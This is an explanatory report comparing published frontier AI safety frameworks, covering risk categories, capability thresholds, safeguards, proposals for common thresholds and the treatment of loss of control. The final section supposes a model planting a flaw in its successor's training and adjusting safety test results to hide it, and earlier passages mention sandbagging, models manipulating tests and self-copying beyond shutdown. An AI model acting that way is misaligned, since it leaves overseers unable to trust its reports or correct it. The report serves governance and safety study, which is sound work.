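# Frontier safety frameworks of technology companies: risk categories, update commitments and loss of control

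## What a frontier safety framework is and who has published one

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major attack on infrastructure. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023, and by early December 2026 at least thirteen developers had published one. Companies began the practice voluntarily, but lawmakers have since taken it up. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

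### The parts of a framework

The core of a framework is a promise that if tests show a model can do something dangerous, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. Seven parts of the framework make this promise usable.

A company starts by choosing its risk categories, the kinds of severe harm it commits to assessing, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each category, it writes a threat model that describes who could cause the harm with an AI model and by what steps. The threat model determines what is worth measuring. For example, if the concern is a novice who knows the theory but fails in the laboratory, testing the AI model on textbook biology reveals little about the danger.

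A threshold is a stated level of capability, behaviour or risk at which the company must strengthen its protections or take a formal decision. Evaluations are tests of how close a model is to that threshold. Their results can easily be too low, because a model that does badly on a careless prompt may do much better for a determined user. Some companies therefore promise to draw out a model's full ability before they judge it, which is called elicitation.

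Some safeguards restrict how the model is used, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter. Someone must then decide whether the residual risk, the danger that remains after the safeguards, is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. The last part of the framework is the update clause, which sets the rules for reviewing and changing the document.

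Many frameworks lack some of these parts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve contained deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and an update clause. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven promised to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. The three without thresholds came from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The lack of thresholds is the most serious gap, because without them nobody can tell when a company must act on its promises. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague threshold counts the same as an exact one.

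### One threshold from category to update clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its first threshold concerns "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist, and a separate threshold covers new ones.

The risk category is chemical and biological weapons. Under version 2.2, the equivalent threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The threat model is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who uses an AI model to make or obtain such a weapon and then deploy it. A model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly help" such people with weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", so deciding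 whether a model has reached the threshold is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic also does not fix its tests in advance, writing that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model the report covers. METR describes tests of this kind that Anthropic ran on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much access to the model helped novices, measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

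The safeguards attached to the threshold go by the name ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include:

- classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed
- access controls that exempt trusted users from those classifiers
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards on purpose, along with bug bounties for outsiders who find a way through and intelligence on real attackers
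- security controls.

Anthropic may change the specifics but commits to keeping measures that are at least as robust. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has also built an automated system to test them by finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The company compared the system with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic set the goal of matching or exceeding everything the bounty hunters had found together, and itself marked that goal complete on 6 October.

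Alongside its own plan, Anthropic publishes a more ambitious standard that it recommends to the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic commits to a set of protections and expects them to meet the standard continuously, but it does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

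The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any development or deployment that follows. The report must analyse the residual risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must give explicit approval.

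Under Anthropic's update clause, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. It issued five versions under this clause between February and July 2026.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dated 26 September 2023. Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, and METR had already been consulting with several parties on the concept. METR asked a developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop. A good policy would have five components:

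- limits, the observations that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections, the measures needed to contain catastrophic risk
- evaluation, the procedures for catching early warning signs
- response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, including a check on rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

METR's own example also concerned biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not keep users from getting this help, it would have to not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

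METR argued that both people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who thought that fear premature could accept such a rule, because development would continue unless the danger appeared and would then halt. The argument depends on tests that detect danger reliably without constant false alarms, and METR conceded that the science was too new to promise that. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. METR allowed that a developer facing reckless rivals might in some cases keep scaling, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

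Anthropic's first policy, of 19 September 2023, was, as written, stricter than the current one. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them.

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* counted sixteen signatory companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them.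 Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also reports a promise to assess risks at every stage of a model's life.

The promise not to develop or deploy is strong on paper, but each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. A company that never publishes a threshold has set no specific limit that it could breach.

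### Who has published and who has not

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework by December 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which did not sign at Seoul, released a policy on 3 December 2026, bringing the number of companies with one to at least thirteen.

| Developer | Title of the framework (for the first twelve, as of December 2025) |
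|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
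| xAI | Risk Management Framework |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| DeepSeek | AI Systemic Risk Management Policy (summary, December 2026) |

Several of these documents have changed since METR's count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

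Six signatories had not published a frontier safety framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. Two others had published documents that only partly met the commitment. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. All eight were months past the Seoul deadline.

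DeepSeek's policy has most of the usual parts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four risk categories: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. A model weaker than the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, needs only to pass the standard safety assessment. One that matches or beats them needs approval from a new ethics committee before DeepSeek releases its weights. For a model at the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek must also show a sufficient margin between the model's residual risk and the company's red lines. Because the tiers depend on what rivals have released, the same model could fall into a lower tier a year later without becoming less dangerous.

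Other leading Chinese developers have published much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run tests in private, and a test result is not a framework. But METR listed none of the nine as publishers of a framework in December 2025, and only DeepSeek is known to have published one since, which leaves eight without a known framework. The evidence is firmest for MiniMax and Z.AI (the current name of Zhipu AI), which METR named as signatories that had not published. The other six never signed, so their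 absence from METR's index, which covers signatories, is weaker evidence.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control, one of DeepSeek's four risk categories, means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. METR described an early example in its 2023 proposal, in which a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles might spread to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down.

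xAI's framework has two major risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. In malicious use, a person supplies the harmful aim and the model carries it out. The two risks call for different safeguards. A filter that refuses questions about nerve agents can hinder a malicious user, but it does little about a model that is itself evading oversight. To address that, a developer has to restrict what the system can reach and monitor what it does.

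Tests for misuse and loss of control also differ. For misuse, a developer mainly needs to know what a model can do, since someone will always be willing to misuse it. For loss of control, the developer also needs to know what the model tends to do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes models that are able to deceive from those that are also inclined to. Inclination is harder to test, and Anthropic notes that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests.

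Misuse and loss of control can overlap. In METR's example, a terrorist group might release the self-copying program on purpose, so that misuse leads to loss of control. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is distinct from both. A misaligned model is still under control if staff can switch it off at once, and a worm may be impossible to stop even if it follows its author's instructions exactly.

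### What the evidence can show

The text of a framework shows what a company has promised, and successive versions show how those promises have changed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each. These scores measure how complete a document is, so a company could do well on every criterion and still ignore its own rules. Whether the promises bind the company only becomes clear when a model comes near a threshold and following the framework would require the company to give something up.

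## Which risks the frameworks name

Almost every framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies disagree about which other risks to include, and they set different thresholds even for the same category. As a result, one company could have to halt development of a model that another could continue developing under its existing safeguards.

### How companies choose their categories

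A company first has to decide how bad a harm must be before its framework applies. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figures and reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "severe" from "significant" harm, also without figures.

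OpenAI then applies five conditions before it sets thresholds for a risk:

- Someone can trace a plausible path from the model to the harm.
- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is new, meaning that the same actor could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could remedy it once it had begun.

OpenAI classes abilities that meet all five of its criteria as Tracked Categories. Some that fall short become Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes to a disaster and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

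The table below compares thirteen companies. Anthropic's row describes version 3.4 of its policy, and Google DeepMind's describes version 3.1, of 17 April 2026. OpenAI's row combines version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, of 15 April 2025, with the legal document that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September. The nine rows from Meta to Magic describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions, so their rows may understate what their frameworks now cover.

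"No" means the framework has no separate category for the risk. "Indirect" means the company covers the risk through a related category, such as misalignment, autonomy or automated research.

| Company | CBRN | Cyber | Automated AI R&D | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | No | Yes | No | Indirect | Automated research in fields such as energy and weapons |
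| OpenAI | Yes, but no nuclear or radiological thresholds | Yes | Yes | Legal document only, without tiers | Yes, in the legal document | Under study: long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Indirect | None |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | None |
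| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Indirect | No | Indirect | Advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Indirect | None |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Indirect | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | No | No | Child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Naver | Within general misuse | No | No | No | Yes | General misuse |
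| Magic | Biological | Yes | Yes | No | Indirect | Autonomous replication |
| DeepSeek | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |

Sandbagging, in OpenAI's row, is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test.

A "yes" means only that a company has named the risk, and companies can treat the same risk differently. Microsoft, for example, includes AI research in a wider category of advanced autonomy, while Amazon sets a separate threshold for it.

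### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons are the best case for comparison, because nearly all the companies worry about them and several have written detailed thresholds.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Making and deploying existing kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential | Not stated | Keeps or improves its ASL-3 protections |
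| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying new weapons without a scarce specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Extends protections of that strength to more uses and advises policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Requires safeguards before outside release, and security during development |
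| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | A highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production of a regulated or new one | Not stated | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks causing significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI | Reviews the remaining risk before outside release |
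| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Adds a safety case and recommends stronger security |
| xAI, August 2025 | Anyone who asks | Answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted queries | No comparison | Treats the risk as too high for deployment |

Anthropic defines its higher threshold most precisely. A model would reach it by enabling a team to go from designing an agent to releasing it without recruiting a world-leading specialist, whom the team would otherwise need. There are perhaps only hundreds of such specialists. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the weapon would have to be capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

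OpenAI's Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, and the second covers cases that Anthropic's higher threshold does not. For example, a model connected to laboratory equipment would meet the second condition if it could synthesize a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI would then have to stop developing the model until it had suitable safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model would reach at most the lower threshold because the pathogen is not new. Anthropic already maintains the protections for that level, so it could continue development.

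The companies can classify less extreme cases differently too. Suppose a model enables novices to make a known chemical agent likely to kill dozens of people. OpenAI's High threshold, as worded, covers help with a known chemical threat, but OpenAI could read it narrowly because its document is about harm to thousands. Google DeepMind might place the model only at its tracked level, since the harm would be significant but not severe. Anthropic might find no "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

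A company that uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline will count more of a new model's help as new than one that uses recent AI models. Meta's framework set a stricter condition for its highest level, that a model "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. If an equally capable model were already available, Meta could argue that its own did not meet that condition.

xAI's limit measures something else. The other thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards, whereas xAI's August 2025 text set a ceiling on how often the finished system answers restricted queries. A highly capable model could therefore cross every line at the other companies and still satisfy xAI by refusing often enough. The ceiling is also looser than it sounds. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried twenty rewordings would have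 a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, but a persistent attacker will try more than once. The number is easy for an outsider to check, which is more than most thresholds offer.

Two companies could define a threshold in the same words and still decide differently whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out. When one company declares a crossing and another does not, the first may simply be more cautious rather than have a more capable model.

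Nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. Google DeepMind includes them in its single CBRN category, but OpenAI moved them to its Research Categories in 2025. It argued that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. This is a sensible reason to involve governments, but the move leaves OpenAI with no threshold of its own to apply if its argument turns out to be wrong.

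### Cyberattacks

OpenAI again has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to a system's defenders, against many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

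Google DeepMind has one level, for a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) judges this to be roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High level. But OpenAI defines its level by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers the damage that would follow. A model might therefore reach High at OpenAI but stay below Google DeepMind's level if defenders could repair flaws as quickly as it found them. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

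The table in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A model with the same abilities would not cross any cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, recognised that models might greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, but left the threshold and safeguards for later because they were "not clear at present". As Anterola and colleagues point out, version 3.0 removed the category without specifying either. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 explains the removal.

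Two passages in the current policy suggest a possible reason. Anthropic limits the document to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it may think that cyberattacks rarely threaten global systems on that scale. It also handles legal requirements in separate documents, and its compliance framework for California covers cyber offence. The company continues to test models for cyber abilities, but its voluntary policy includes no commitment about which result would call for stronger safeguards. The uncertainty of 2025 justifies that gap less now that OpenAI has placed a model at its highest cyber level.

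### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biological and cyber risks. It removed the category in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems need solutions at the level of systems or society. It pointed to its existing ban on using its products to manipulate political views and to its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI also concluded that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, but did not specify which one it failed. It was probably the requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it.

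Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over OpenAI's revised framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats such as self-replication, while others had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI brought manipulation back thirteen months later in the legal document, which defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The EU's Code of Practice, which the document has to satisfy, names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must address. OpenAI's own view seems to have changed little. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

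The preference for monitoring is reasonable because a single message from an influence operation can look harmless. The danger often becomes visible only in the pattern across many accounts, which a laboratory test of one model will not reveal. But monitoring works only while the developer can see how people are using the model, so it cannot cover released or stolen weights.

Google DeepMind does set a threshold, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company labels this level exploratory and recommends no more security for it than for its biological and cyber levels, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. To check whether a model had reached the threshold, an outsider would still need to know which contexts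 the company has identified and how large a change in belief counts as substantial.

### Automated AI research and development

Companies' frameworks include the ability to improve other AI systems, which does not directly hurt anyone, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, before anyone is ready. Anthropic gives this as its reason for testing models' ability to do AI research first, although its category also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could appear faster than its oversight could identify the risks, including risks to human control of the system.

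Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two things happens. The first is full substitution, in which models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which has several conditions of its own:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate.
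- That rate is double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

"Twice the rate" means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, the methods that determine how much a developer gets from that power, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because progress compounds, two normal years bring an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate therefore raises the yearly increase from about 9 times to about 81 times, not 18.

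If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to meet this standard, as much as they normally improve in three years. Anthropic also warns against confusing its measure with doubling researchers' productivity, since twice as much research effort does not necessarily yield twice as much progress. In July 2026, the company clarified that the measure also excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere and leaves the overall pace unchanged.

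OpenAI's High level comes much earlier. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be an AI research scientist better than any human. The other would be progress as large as the jump from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

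Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Under these definitions, the same development could meet one company's threshold but not another's. If automation tripled the pace of progress for a year, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold measure, though OpenAI might still declare Critical because of the research agent itself. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so the company would have to judge whether its threshold had been met. Models that could replace a company's entire research staff at four times the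 price would meet Anthropic's substitution test but fail Google DeepMind's because of the cost.

The consequences differ at least as much. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends its highest security level for full automation, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt it. The company would also require a safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems. It would also pursue unusually ambitious security research and submit its published risk findings to external review. Anthropic's framework lists no automatic halt at this threshold, although the company has separate commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

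### Frameworks that start from the use of a model

Unlike most of the other companies, NVIDIA and Cohere consider where people will use a model before considering what it could do at its most dangerous. NVIDIA assigns a risk score based on a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Cohere assesses how likely and serious a harm would be in its customers' setting. This approach covers ordinary failures, such as discriminatory outputs or insecure code, which most frontier frameworks leave out.

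This fits their businesses. Cohere mainly sells AI to other companies and often knows how a customer wants to use it. NVIDIA supplies chips and models that others build into their own products. A model that summarises invoices and one that controls industrial machinery may share most of their parts and still pose very different risks.

The approach works less well when the developer cannot control how a model is used. Someone may repurpose a general model, and anyone who downloads an open model's weights can ignore its intended domain. A framework for such models still needs a capability threshold. Where access is tightly controlled, the domain of use provides useful information that a capability threshold alone does not.

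### The proposal for common thresholds

To address these differences, Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that companies share a common minimum for each risk and a common way to measure it, while remaining free to set stricter limits. They worry that when thresholds can't be compared, a company with weak rules can claim the same level of safety as a company with strong ones, which puts pressure on all companies to relax their rules.

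For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause $1 million in damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI has added $40 million. Restricting access to a tenth of the public level would reduce that addition to $4 million. The calculation accounts for both what the AI can do and how it is released, so it connects OpenAI's kind of threshold with Google DeepMind's.

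The cyber proposal sets out increasing levels of capability. A model reaches the lowest level when it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. The higher levels concern finding vulnerabilities independently and then breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. No model from before 2026 had completed the simulated attack. In the results Anterola and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both had already reached the lowest level.

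The rule for that rung is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, so it requires the lower bound of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson method the proposal specifies, a single success always meets this condition. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25 percent. Requiring several successes or a minimum success rate would solve the problem.

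The money estimates are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion, which implies that full public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. Many of the inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves, and they compare an annual total with a legal limit that applies to a single incident. The estimate supports careful control of access, but it is too rough to serve as a legal limit.

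Anterola and colleagues could not set a biological minimum because the available evidence was too limited. This is a serious gap in the proposal, since biological weapons are among the risks that companies most widely recognise. A minimum for automated AI research was easier to set. The method is to measure AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Anterola and colleagues conclude that one minimum of this kind can cover the wording of all three leading companies.

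Outsiders could already check parts of the scheme, such as performance on the simulated attack, but no authority can enforce it across companies. California's SB 53, for instance, penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, however weak that framework is.

### Risks that are not on the list

A shared list of thresholds would make companies easier to compare, but it could also keep them focused on dangers they already understand. Under OpenAI's criteria, for example, a risk can become a Tracked Category only if it has a known route to harm and a workable test, which excludes even serious dangers that nobody has foreseen or can yet measure. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks.

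Companies have left some room to add newly discovered risks. OpenAI can promote a Research Category once it understands the risk better, and Google DeepMind commits to keep looking for new areas of severe risk. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it chose which threats to assess. None of these commitments sets a deadline for adding a new risk.

Dropping the list of named risks would be worse, because an outsider can check whether a company ran its biological tests, but a promise to consider every possible risk is almost impossible to verify. Frameworks could combine a common minimum for known dangers with open-ended testing, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of harms. For the open-ended testing to affect a release, companies would also need a rule for handling findings that fit none of their categories.

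## Loss of control in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks

A threshold for loss of control is harder to set than one for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a model that can deceive people may also be able to deceive its testers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written rules for loss of control, but only OpenAI names it as a risk category, and only in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. Anthropic handles it mainly through a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and Google DeepMind through a category that combines misalignment with automated AI research.

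### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

One threshold in Anthropic's framework covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of pursuing goals on their own and of subterfuge. A system reaches the threshold if these conditions make it plausible that it could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

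Reliance and access depend on what the developer does with a model. A model could therefore cross the threshold without further training if its developer let it edit the code that trains the next model, and drop back below it if the developer removed that access. Removing access would not bring a model back below Anthropic's biological thresholds, which depend only on what the model can help people do.

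Anthropic is concerned with indirect sabotage that may take years to cause harm. For example, an AI company might use a model both to write training code for its successor and to run the successor's safety tests. The model could plant a flaw in the training and then adjust the test results to hide it. There would be no immediate harm, but the company would have built a more powerful system with a hidden defect and good safety scores. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, and later perhaps to systems in government. The threshold covers both sabotage that someone deliberately directs and sabotage that results from a mistake in training.

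The threshold requires little evidence, only that the harm be "plausible", but the harm must be as severe as a "global catastrophe". A model that ignored a shutdown order to finish a customer's task would be out of its users' control, but it would not reach this threshold unless it could also make a global catastrophe more likely.

At the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument can be simple at first. If the model is too limited to do serious damage unnoticed, the developer can show that and stop there. As the model improves, Anthropic expects the argument to combine several kinds of support:

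- internal barriers, access restrictions and code review that leave the model few opportunities
- tests showing that the model cannot carry out irreversible sabotage
- monitoring of the model's behaviour, or limits on how staff use it
- evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users.

Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since people can usually repair damage they know about. Detection is therefore central to the argument. Evidence that a model is unable to carry out sabotage is the most reliable kind for as long as the model remains unable, because it holds whatever the model is inclined to do. Evidence that a model is not inclined to sabotage is the least reliable, since a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. But developers have to depend more on this second kind of evidence as their models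 become more capable.

Anthropic recommends this argument to the whole industry but does not promise to make it. In its published Risk Reports, it plans to describe its systems' capabilities and inclinations, its monitoring practices and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the industry standard continually but does not guarantee that it will. For biological weapons, by contrast, it commits to maintaining particular protections. A Risk Report creates a weak commitment, because Anthropic promises either to keep following the practices it describes or to report noteworthy departures.

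Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations because it sees a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning is more convincing for misuse than for sabotage. Anthropic's restraint achieves less against misuse when attackers can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, but a rival's carelessness doesn't make Anthropic's model any safer inside Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could reply that strict internal controls slow its research, and that falling behind would leave the most advanced systems to less careful companies. That supports keeping the option to continue development, but it is a weaker reason not to promise measures that slow research less, such as code review.

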